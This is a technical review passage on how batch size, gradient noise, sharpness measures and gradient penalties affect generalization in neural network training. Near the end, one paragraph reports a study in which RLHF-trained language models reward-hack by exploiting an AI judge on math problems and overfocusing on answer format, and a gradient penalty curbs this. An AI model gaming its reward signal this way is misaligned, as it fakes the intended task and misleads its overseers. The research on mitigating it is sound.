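With CIFAR's 50,000 training images, large-batch training made 10 updates per epoch and small-batch training about 195. According to Smith and colleagues, the 2016 comparison also held the learning rate constant as the batch size rose. The large-batch networks therefore had both less noise and fewer updates, with no larger steps to compensate.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the generalization gap to large-batch runs making too few updates. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size. Each further unit of distance therefore takes several times as many updates as the one before, so a run with few updates stays close to where it began. Keskar's group had already found that their small-batch solutions lay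 3 to 10 times as far from the start as their large-batch ones. Hoffer and colleagues argued that flat minima are far from the start and that large-batch runs stop before reaching them. They did not reject the idea that flat minima generalize better.

Keskar's networks had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer's group found that a plateau doesn't show that training has run long enough. When they kept the high initial learning rate long after the validation error had levelled off, the error fell further once they lowered the rate.

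They then changed the large-batch recipe in three stages. First they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, which keeps the random part of each update the same size. Next they altered batch normalization, a layer that rescales each unit's output using the average and spread of the current batch. A larger batch makes those statistics less random, so they computed them over "ghost" batches of 128 images inside the large one. Finally they trained for more epochs, until the large-batch run had made as many updates as the small-batch run. The results for ResNet-44, a 44-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 appear below with a rough noise estimate from the random-walk formula, which gives a variance of Tη²σ²/B after T updates.

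| Run | Updates, relative to small batch | Variance of random movement, relative to small batch | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 images | 1 | 1 | 92.83% |
| 4,096 images, same learning rate | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 86.10% |
| With higher learning rate | 1/32 | 1/32 | 89.30% |
| With ghost batches as well | 1/32 | 1/32 | 90.50% |
| With 32 times as many epochs as well | 1 | 1 | 93.07% |

The other five networks behaved similarly. After the last change, each large-batch network was either more accurate than its small-batch counterpart or within 0.13 points of it. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from the number of updates and not from batch size itself. But as the calculation in the table shows, the last change restored both the number of updates and the total random movement, so either could have closed the gap.

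Another of their tests suggests that noise matters. They left the learning rate alone and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number averaging 1, which adds noise without lengthening the average step. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate. In *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (2020), Mori and Ueda later increased the noise in large-batch training, again without changing the learning rate or batch size, and found that it could then generalize better than small-batch training.

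The ImageNet result of Goyal and colleagues shows that making fewer updates need not do harm. They trained for 90 epochs with both batch sizes, which took about 450,000 updates with 256 images per batch and 14,000 with 8,192. Validation error, averaged over five runs each, was 23.60 percent for the small batch and 23.74 percent for the large one, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The linear scaling rule, here a 32-fold increase in the learning rate, kept the total random movement the same.

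The error depended heavily on how the learning rate was set. With a batch of 8,192 images, it was 41.67 percent at the small batch's learning rate, 26.22 percent with square-root scaling, and 24.84 percent with the full 32-fold increase applied from the first step. Goyal's group checked whether this last run, which had no gradual start, had failed to fit the training data or had fitted it and failed to generalize. Its error was about 2.1 points higher than the small batch's on training images and only 1.2 points higher on validation images. They therefore described the difficulty as an optimization problem, and found no separate loss of generalization once they had solved it. For batches of 16,000 images and more, the training error was also visibly worse throughout training.

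This does not directly contradict the 2016 experiment, which used batches of a tenth of the training set. A batch of 8,192 is only 0.6 percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A tenth would be 128,000 images, and training with the linear scaling rule diverged beyond about 65,000.

### Equal steps and a tuned learning rate

By 2018 the case for a real small-batch advantage looked weak. Shallue's group argued that much of the apparent advantage came from badly tuned learning rates or from comparing batch sizes after the same number of epochs. Smith and colleagues designed an experiment to address both objections. They trained a Wide-ResNet, an image classifier with wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for exactly 9,765 updates at eight batch sizes from 256 to 32,768 images. At each size they tried a range of learning rates, training 15 networks per rate and averaging the best 12. They computed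 the batch-normalization statistics over 64 images throughout to keep this source of randomness constant.

| Batch size (images) | Passes over the data | Final training loss | Best learning rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 4 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 8 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 4 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 32 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 32 | 89.9% |

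Increasing the batch size from 2,048 to 32,768 images lowered test accuracy by 5 points and also lowered training loss. If the larger batch had only slowed learning, training loss would have been higher. The networks instead fitted the training images better and did worse on new ones, so the larger batch led to a systematically different function. This result is the clearest evidence in this dispute for the "fork in the road".

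The largest batch went through the dataset 6,400 times, and that repetition might have caused the damage, but two checks suggest that it did not. Shorter runs at 16,384 images were no more accurate. And when Smith's group trained the same network for up to 6,400 epochs with batches of only 64 images, its accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs instead of falling. (A version without batch normalization did get worse after 400 epochs, so the second check applies only to the normalized network.)

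The long runs at batch size 64 further supported the view that noise helps generalization. As the number of epochs rose from 50 to 6,400, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the rate that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. Large, noisy steps therefore helped generalization even when there was ample time to take small ones. When the group tuned the initial and final rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant above 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell. They concluded that noise helps mainly early in training.

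They attribute the drop in accuracy to the temperature, η/B, which has to fall once the curvature of the loss stops η from rising with B. The table only partly supports this explanation. The best run with batches of 8,192 images had a quarter of the temperature of the best run with 16,384, yet it was 2 points more accurate. Smith and colleagues derived the temperature theory for learning rates well below the curvature limit, so it may not describe runs this close to the limit. The accuracy drop is well established, but the evidence that temperature explains its size is weaker.

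They found similar drops in a larger image network on CIFAR-100, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They limit their conclusions to the architectures and learning-rate schedule they used. The harmful batches were also very large relative to the dataset. A batch of 16,384 images is a third of CIFAR-10's training set, and a batch of a sixth of the set scored only 0.3 points below the best result.

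Other explanations for the gap do not involve noise. In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) consider a table of a layer's outputs on one batch, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. As columns are added, the outputs come closer to being redundant combinations of one another. They argue that this makes optimization unstable. In their experiments, near-redundancy rose with batch size. But a wider table tends to have this property whatever the network has learned, so the correlation is weak evidence that redundancy causes the gap. The mechanism also predicts a worse fit to the training data, but Smith's large-batch runs fit it better.

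### Why linear scaling breaks down

If raising η with B keeps the noise constant, it is not obvious why accuracy eventually falls. Li and colleagues derived a condition for this failure in networks with normalization layers. Multiplying the weights of such a network by a constant leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weight vector, while weight decay shortens it.

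Let R be the squared length of the weight vector and λ the strength of weight decay. As before, G is the exact gradient and Σ the covariance of single-example gradients. The lengthening and shortening balance when, approximately,

$$2\lambda R = \eta\left(|G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

Now multiply both η and B by k. If the gradients themselves do not change, the right-hand side becomes

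$$k\,\eta\,|G|^2 + \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Under the scaling rule, the noise term stays the same, as intended, but the gradient term becomes k times as large. With small batches, the noise term is much larger than the gradient term, so the change has little effect. Once the two terms are of similar size, the large-batch run settles at a different weight length and no longer matches the small-batch run.

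Li's group call the imitation successful if the squared weight length, the squared gradient and the rescaled noise each stay within a factor C of their small-batch values. They prove that this must fail when

$$k > C^2\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B\,|G|^2}\right).$$

In their experiments, C² = 2 predicted the failures well. With that value, the largest usable batch when noise dominates is about 2·tr(Σ)/|G|². This is twice the simple gradient noise scale of McCandlish's group, measured after the small-batch run has settled. One small-batch run is enough to estimate it. For a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, the estimated breakdown came at a batch size of about 1,024 images.

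The group also simulated the continuous random process that SGD is supposed to approximate, by taking many smaller steps with amplified noise. When linear scaling failed, ordinary SGD lost accuracy but the continuous process stayed accurate, even though both had the same nominal ratio of η to B. A drop in accuracy beyond the range of the scaling rule can therefore come from steps that are too large rather than from too little noise.

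### The rescaling argument

The disputes over steps and noise leave open whether sharpness has anything to do with generalization. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of sharpness cannot support the claim as it stands. Their argument uses networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For any α > 0,

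$$\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z).$$

Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α therefore multiplies its outputs by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. The new network gives the same output as the old one on every possible input, so it generalizes equally well. Its loss surface has a different shape, however. With the two layers' weights written as θ₁ and θ₂, and the curvature matrix split into blocks to match, the rescaling has this effect:

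$$\begin{pmatrix} H_{11} & H_{12} \\ H_{21} & H_{22} \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} H_{11}/\alpha^2 & H_{12} \\ H_{21} & \alpha^2 H_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The effect appears even in a network with two weights, whose output is θ₂·max(0, θ₁x). If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², then the weights θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 are a minimum where the largest curvature is 2. Multiplying θ₁ by α = 10 and dividing θ₂ by the same number gives θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 0.1. This leaves the function unchanged but raises the largest curvature to about 100. With α = 100, it is about 10,000.

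Dinh and colleagues extend the result to several definitions of flatness. Any minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalents whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large, and in deep networks many curvatures can be made large at once. Measures based on the worst loss within a fixed distance of the minimum also fail, because if the first layer's weights are shrunk enough, setting them all to zero counts as a small change, which makes the network's output constant. If flatness means the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, every minimum is equally flat, because that volume is always infinite.

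The one exception was the version of Keskar's measure that searches random slices of the weight space. The group could not construct a counterexample to it for plain ReLU networks, but they did find one for networks with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately.

The rescaling argument refutes the general claim that sharp minima generalize badly. It does not explain away the 2016 correlation, because nobody had rescaled the large-batch networks, and both groups of networks used the same architecture and optimizer. Differences in weight size may still have affected the comparison, however. All six of Keskar's networks used batch normalization, which makes the output insensitive to the size of the weights feeding into each normalized layer. Making those weights 10 times as large leaves the function unchanged but makes the curvature 100 times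 smaller. The small-batch solutions had moved much further from their starting points, and if that left them with larger weights, some of their apparent flatness would reflect weight size rather than what the network computes.

### Measures that survive rescaling

The natural repair is to judge each change relative to the size of the weight it affects. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this. In its worst-case form it is

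$$S = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where ρ is the largest allowed proportional change. With ρ = 0.01, each weight may move by 1 percent. In the two-weight example, the worst change raises both weights by 1 percent, which raises their product from 1 to 1.0201 and the loss from 0 to about 0.0002. The result is the same for every α, because a weight that is 10 times as large may move 10 times as far.

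Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, also list other proposed measures, including one based on the Fisher–Rao metric, one based on the trace of the curvature matrix and one that rescales the weights using a theoretical bound on generalization error. Adaptive sharpness had predicted test error well on small image datasets, and they tested whether it does so more widely.

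They tested two hypotheses. The stronger is that sharpness and test error rise together. The weaker is only that the flattest networks generalize well, so some sharp networks could too. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and 0 if there is no pattern. Because scaling up a network's outputs can by itself change its sharpness, they computed the sharpness measures both with and without first normalizing the outputs.

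The first test used 56 vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind most language models to images. They were trained from scratch on ImageNet and had test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. Sharpness did not identify the better networks. When sharpness was measured without normalizing the networks' outputs, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error, both on ordinary test images and on unusual ones such as sketches.

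For the second test, the group used 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. Nearly all the versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness again failed to predict ordinary test error. On three collections of unfamiliar images (artistic renderings, sketches and photographs chosen to be difficult), flatter models consistently did worse. The learning rate is a likely reason, because high rates during fine-tuning produced flatter models but also overwrote features from CLIP's original training that worked well on unusual images. Flatness itself therefore probably did not cause the errors.

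A third test is more informative about chance differences, because it used 50 of McCoy's 100 BERT models, which differ only in random seed. Their error on one group of trick questions ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative, so adaptive sharpness did not distinguish the models that relied on the shortcut from those that avoided it.

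Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to the kind of setting where the earlier successes had occurred. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with at most 1 percent training error, and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among convolutional networks trained with the same alterations to the images, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with the other. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. The pattern was even less clear on images corrupted with blur, noise and similar damage. Sharpness closely tracked the learning rate, which helps to predict test error only where high learning rates are beneficial.

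The listed differences between these networks do not include batch size, so applying the results to batch size is an inference. The inference is reasonable because batch size and learning rate both control the noise, but networks that differed only in batch size might behave more regularly.

The group also give a reason to doubt that any single measure will work, which is that the kind of flatness that helps depends on the data. In a simple regression model whose coefficients are each a product of two weights, average-case adaptive sharpness can equal the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest of them. A solution with a small sum is likely to generalize if only a few inputs matter, but a solution without any large coefficient is more likely to do so if every input matters a little.

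Wen, Li and Ma (2023) reach a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Depending on the data and architecture, flatness can guarantee generalization, or the flattest networks can generalize badly. In some of the cases where the flattest networks can generalize badly, algorithms that seek flat minima still find networks that generalize well, so flatness alone cannot explain the algorithms' success.

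*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares batch size with another influence on sharpness, the amount of training data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different fractions of the same dataset. They then estimated the volume of the basin around each solution by measuring how far the weights could move in 500 random directions before the training loss passed a threshold. On the loss surface of a small part of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the networks trained on that part alone lay in large basins. Networks trained on more data also fitted the small part, but lay in much smaller basins and generalized far better.

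When the group varied only batch size, however, larger basins again went with higher test accuracy. They suggest that the link between flatness and generalization depends on what produced the difference in flatness. They propose that among the solutions training can easily find on a given dataset, the flat ones are usually better, but the best solutions are sharp and rare. Adding data shrinks the large, poor basins faster than the small, good ones, so training becomes more likely to find the good ones. The 2016 correlation thus has some support when batch size is varied on small image datasets and ordinary test accuracy is the measure, but it does not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

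### Stability of the weights and stability of the inputs

The hope that flat minima would make networks robust depends partly on using "robust" in two senses. A network can be robust to changes in its weights, meaning that its loss stays low when further training, rounding or added noise moves them. Sharpness measures how the loss responds to such changes. A network can also be robust to changes in its inputs, meaning that its answers stay correct when the pictures or requests differ from the training data. Keskar and colleagues made this distinction between robustness "to the solution" and robustness "to the data".

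In the two-weight network, the versions with α = 1 and α = 10 give the same output for every input. But adding 0.01 to the second weight raises the loss by 0.00005 when α = 1 and by 0.005, or 100 times as much, when α = 10. Knowing which version is flatter therefore doesn't help predict how either will handle a new input.

There is a mathematical connection, which explains why the hope was plausible. Suppose that an input x changes by a small amount δ, and that the first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. For that one input, the change has the same effect as altering the weights:

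$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right)x.$$

A network that tolerates every such weight change will tolerate the corresponding input change. But each input requires a different weight change, whereas a sharpness measure applies one change to the whole training set. Sharpness also uses the loss on training examples, so it does not cover a new kind of input that the network already got wrong. For example, a classifier that identifies stars by their position in the picture could lie in a very flat minimum and still fail on pictures where the stars are in different positions.

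Dinh and colleagues point out that a direct measure of a network's sensitivity to its inputs depends on how those inputs are represented, since stretching or compressing their coordinates changes the gradients without changing the predictions. Training for stability under input changes also does not necessarily improve ordinary test accuracy. When Keskar's group trained large-batch networks on examples altered to mislead them, a method known as adversarial training, generalization did not improve.

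Flatness is thus most relevant to a model's dispositions when the model is trained further. If two models behave alike but one lies in a flatter minimum, a small movement of its weights should disturb its fit to the original data less. This prediction is limited, because fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of a new loss, often beyond the small region that sharpness describes, and because a model's training loss can stay low while its behavior in unfamiliar situations changes. Researchers have to measure the model's behavior to learn whether a trait survives further training, as in work on the stability of emergent misalignment.

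## Full-batch training with a penalty in place of noise

Gradient noise could help generalization by randomly moving the weights out of bad regions. It could also help through its average effect on training, which developers could calculate and add to the loss as a penalty, without any randomness. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derived such an effect. Later experiments tested whether a penalty of this kind could close the accuracy gap between large and small batches.

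### Deriving the penalty

Consider first a network that trains on the whole dataset at every step. Gradient flow is the path its weights would take if they moved downhill continuously. A real step instead goes in a straight line along the gradient at its starting point. With G for the exact gradient and H for the curvature matrix, gradient flow starting at w arrives after time η at

$$w - \eta G + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 HG + \dots$$

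An actual gradient descent step moves the weights from w to w − ηG. Barrett and Dherin had already found that adding (η/4)|G|² to the original loss gives a slightly different loss whose flow ends almost exactly where the step does. The gradient of |G|² is 2HG, so over time η the added term moves the weights by −½η²HG, which cancels the extra term in the original flow.

Smith and Dherin's group extended this to an epoch of SGD, in which each example appears once across m = N/B batches. G_j and H_j are the gradient and curvature of batch j's loss at the start of the epoch.

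1. Before training reaches batch j, the earlier batches have moved the weights by −η times the sum of their gradients. This changes batch j's gradient by H_j times that movement. Up to second order, the epoch therefore ends at

$$w - m\eta G + \eta^2\sum_j\sum_{k<j} H_jG_k.$$

2. Now average over all orders of the batches. Every order has a reverse, so batch k comes before batch j half the time, and the double sum becomes

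$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(m^2HG - \sum_j H_jG_j\Big).$$

3. Gradient flow on the original loss, run for the same total time mη, already contains the term ½m²η²HG. What remains is −½η² times the sum of H_jG_j. Adding η/4 times the average of |G_j|² to the loss produces exactly this movement.

Averaging over the ways of dividing the examples into batches then splits the penalty in two:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}|G|^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

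As before, tr(Σ) is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights. The first penalty discourages steep regions of the loss, and the second discourages regions where gradients differ between examples. The fraction (N − B)/(N − 1) corrects for drawing examples without repeats and is close to 1 when B is much smaller than N.

The result describes only the average over many runs, and it assumes a smooth loss and plain SGD. It also ignores terms of order (Nη/B)³, and Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. In their best CIFAR-10 setting, with η = 1/64 and batches of 32 images, Nη/B was about 24, so the ignored terms could be important unless the loss has very low curvature.

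The variance term in this proof depends on using each example once per epoch. If one batch's gradient is unusually large in some direction, the remaining batches' gradients must be smaller in that direction on average, which is not the case when batches are drawn independently. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the penalty for independent draws as tr(Σ)/B, without the correction factor. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, obtain a similar penalty by applying the single-step result to each batch and averaging, but they do not prove that SGD minimizes it.

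### What happens when batch size and learning rate change

For the earlier example with a million training examples, the two penalties have these strengths:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight on squared gradient (η/4) | Weight on gradient variance (η/4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0000025 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.00025 |

Raising the batch size B a hundredfold makes the variance penalty 100 times weaker. Raising the learning rate η by the same factor restores it, but makes the penalty on the squared gradient 100 times stronger. The two penalties are equal when B is the simple gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|². Scaling η linearly with B therefore preserves nearly all of their combined effect when B is well below that size, but not when B is above it, as in Li's analysis of weight length.

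Scaling η and B together keeps Nη/B fixed, so that ratio does not worsen the proof's error estimate, but a large η can still make the formula fail. The formula is the start of a series in powers of η that stops converging near the limit where training becomes unstable. Near that limit the weights oscillate, and no smooth path describes them well. Large batches can bring training close to this limit even without a higher learning rate. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that the largest curvature of a fully connected network settled close to 2/η with large batches but well below it with small ones.

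### Testing the penalty against random movement

Smith and colleagues added the penalty explicitly while training a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a very low learning rate, 1/512. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty coefficient, 1/64, equalled the best learning rate for training without the penalty. The penalty also helped on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but there the best coefficient and the best learning rate differed by a factor of eight.

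In another experiment, they tried to separate the effect of the penalty from that of random movement. They took n smaller steps on each batch, instead of one, before drawing the next. With a learning rate of η/n for each small step, the movement per batch and its randomness stay about the same, but the predicted penalty is only 1/n as strong. At the best learning rate for each n, test accuracy after the same number of epochs was 93.5 percent for n = 1 and 88.8 percent for n = 16. The 16-step version made 16 times as many updates, so a shortage of updates cannot explain its lower accuracy.

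This is evidence against the view, which Smith and De had favored a year earlier, that the temperature η/B is the full explanation. It does not show that the penalty explains everything, because the 16-step version also became unstable at lower values of η/n, and the theory does not cover behavior near instability.

The penalty also need not change what a network computes. In their simplest experiment, Arditi and colleagues trained a network that multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b. The targets were the inputs plus random noise, so every pair with ab = 1 computes the same function, the best possible one. The noise in SGD still made the weights drift along these pairs towards a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, where the expected squared gradient is smallest. It is 50 times as large at a = 10 and b = 0.1.

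### Matching SGD without random batches

Full-batch training often does badly because it makes too few updates. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) compared batch sizes by training networks on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, which gives full-batch training 80 updates. The full-batch network reached 36.7 percent accuracy on the training images, while every run with batches of 32 to 2,048 images reached 100 percent. Such a comparison cannot show whether noise improves generalization, because the full-batch network had learned so little of the training set.

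Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, redesigned the training recipe to remove this handicap. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at each step. To keep batch normalization from adding randomness, they calculated its statistics over fixed blocks of 128 images. Each row below the second adds a change to the one above it:

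| Training recipe | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The new schedule raised the learning rate from zero to 0.4 over 400 steps, then lowered it gradually. Linear scaling would have given a rate of 39. Clipping shortened any full-dataset gradient longer than 0.25 to that length, which limited the damage from sudden jumps in the loss. The penalty was η/4 times the average squared gradient of the fixed blocks, as in the formula for SGD.

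Longer training, the new schedule and clipping accounted for 18.4 of the 20.3 points that the group recovered. With these changes alone, the training loss was about the same as with SGD, but accuracy was still 1.85 points lower. Better fitting of the training images does not explain this remaining difference, which the penalty removed. The higher learning rate helped only in combination with the penalty. Without the penalty, doubling the rate slightly reduced accuracy.

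Adding the penalty to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 percent, which is within the variation between runs. This suggests that the penalty does not improve every recipe, and it fits the idea that SGD already has much of the penalty's benefit. However, the experiment does not confirm the calculated strength, because the full-batch run's penalty coefficient peaked at 0.2, eight times the 0.025 that the formula gives for the SGD baseline.

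These runs were still partly random because the group randomly flipped and cropped the images. They removed this randomness too by making ten altered versions of the dataset in advance and training on all of them at every step. One such run reached 95.11 percent accuracy, against 95.20 percent for SGD on the same images. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 percent and SGD with a retuned learning rate reached 90.07 percent. The full recipe also did slightly better than SGD on three other architectures and half a percentage point worse on a fourth, VGG-16.

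Full-batch training nearly matched SGD without sampling noise and with one thirty-ninth as many updates. It needed far more computation, because it made ten times as many passes over the data and the penalty required extra gradient calculations. Geiping and colleagues present this result as a counterexample to the belief that random batches are necessary, not as a practical way to train.

### Which penalties close the gap

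CIFAR-10 alone is a weak basis for a general claim. In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022), Novack, Kaur and colleagues tested several penalties on four image datasets, using ResNet-18 with small batches of 128 images and large batches of 5,120. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method, and calculated every penalty over blocks of 128 images within the large batch.

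The gradient penalty uses the squared length of each block's gradient, as in Geiping's experiment. The Fisher penalty is almost the same, but calculates the gradient with labels drawn from the network's predictions instead of the true labels. Two Jacobian penalties measure how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. One gives all classes and examples equal importance, and the other assigns their importance randomly.

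| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Large batch | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| Large batch, gradient penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| Large batch, Fisher penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| Large batch, equal Jacobian penalty | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |
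| Large batch, random Jacobian penalty | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

The gradient penalty closed 72 to 85 percent of the gap, and the Fisher penalty closed all of it on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalties helped somewhat on SVHN but little or not at all elsewhere. A gradient depends on how the outputs respond to the weights and on how each output affects the loss. The Jacobian penalties leave out the second factor, which gives more weight to examples and classes where the prediction is poor. Novack and colleagues suggest that this weighting may be essential.

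Block size also mattered. With blocks of 2,560 images on CIFAR-100, the gradient and Fisher penalties gave 64.23 and 65.44 percent accuracy, both worse than large-batch training without a penalty. Averaging over larger blocks removes most of the variance part of the penalty, so this result suggests that the variance part helps. The pattern did not fully hold on Tiny-ImageNet, where the Fisher penalty still reached 37.71 percent with large blocks.

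A penalty was not always necessary. Novack's group also took the direction of each update from the large batch and its length from one of the small blocks. On CIFAR-10 this method reached 92.16 percent, close to small-batch accuracy, even though the gradients did not shrink and grow during training as they do in small-batch SGD. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.4 percent, against 71.21 percent for SGD in that comparison.

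### Whether Gaussian noise does the same job

If only the amount of randomness matters, adding enough noise to large-batch gradients should make batch size irrelevant. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) tested this while studying differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual private training method clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. It works best with huge batches, yet earlier experiments had found that small batches gave better accuracy with equally strong added noise.

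Sander's group removed the clipping and trained a classifier with 25 million weights on ImageNet for 72,000 steps. At every batch size, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0006 to each weight. The noise vector across all the weights had a typical length of 3, which was longer than the batch gradient throughout the run they measured with 128 images. Small batches still did better than large ones, so the added noise neither replaced nor hid the benefit of batch noise.

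Sander and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 at every batch size. The larger batches might have done better at a higher rate, so the experiment does not show how far tuning could narrow the gap.

The group's noise may have failed to help because it was equally strong in every direction, whereas batch noise is concentrated where the examples' gradients disagree. In Li's earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, Gaussian noise with the same covariance as batch noise restored small-batch accuracy. The two results are compatible if noise has to follow the structure of the data but does not have to come from sampling it. Novack and colleagues similarly found that noise of equal strength in all directions did not close the gap on CIFAR-100, even when each addition partly cancelled the previous one.

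In a much simpler model, Sander's group found that noise can change the function a network learns. They fitted 100 coefficients to 40 examples whose true rule used only five inputs. Many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly but make different predictions on new ones. The model stored each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. SGD found solutions closer to the true rule than full-batch training did, and adding Gaussian noise that shrank as the loss fell brought them closer still. The noise helped because the researchers had chosen a rule that used few inputs.

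### Equal accuracy and equal functions

The CIFAR-10 experiments show that other changes to training can improve accuracy as much as batch noise does, but not that the resulting networks compute the same function. The SGD network and Geiping's best full-batch network each misclassify about 430 of the 10,000 test images. They could misclassify nearly all the same images, or their errors could have no overlap, in which case the networks would disagree on about 860 images.

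None of the main experiments by Smith and Dherin's group, Geiping's group, Novack's group or Sander's group tested networks on inputs from a different distribution than the training data, or compared the networks' predictions image by image.

There is an informal argument that small batches discourage some shortcuts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which snow appears only behind huskies, so a network might associate snow with dogs. Most small batches contain no snowy husky and do not reinforce the association. If one image in 1,000 shows a snowy husky, about 88 percent of batches of 128 contain none, compared with 0.6 percent of batches of 5,120. But when a small batch contains one, that image has 40 times the weight it would have in the larger batch. The average gradient towards the association is therefore the same for both batch sizes, and any protection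 must come from the smaller second-order effects that the penalty describes.

The variance penalty should help protect against rare coincidences, because a cue that matters to only a few images tends to make their gradients differ from the rest. But a shortcut present in almost every training image could make the gradients agree, so the penalty might do little to discourage it. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments tested it.

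The closest evidence for language models comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. In the paper's experiments, an explicit gradient penalty kept models from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics problems and from focusing too much on answer format. A gradient penalty can therefore change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. Smaller batches might not have the same effect, because the researchers added the penalty deliberately and could choose its strength. Smith's formula also covers only plain SGD, and Adam needs a separate analysis.

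## Single-pass and repeated-data language-model training

The experiments on image classifiers mostly used repeated data, whereas language models usually train in a single pass, and this affects how gradient noise could help. On a fixed training set, following the exact gradient leads toward fitting that set, including its chance patterns, and noise might help by disrupting that fit. In a single pass, every batch is a new sample from the whole source of text, so there is no fixed set to memorize. Noise could then help only by leading training to a better solution among several.

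### Fresh data and repeated data

Vyas and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, trained three networks both ways:

| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 128,000 ImageNet images |
| GPT-2 small (124 million weights) | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

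The ImageNet experiments imitated a single pass with ten passes over randomly altered images, because the dataset is too small for a realistic single pass. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, and each result is an average of at least four runs.

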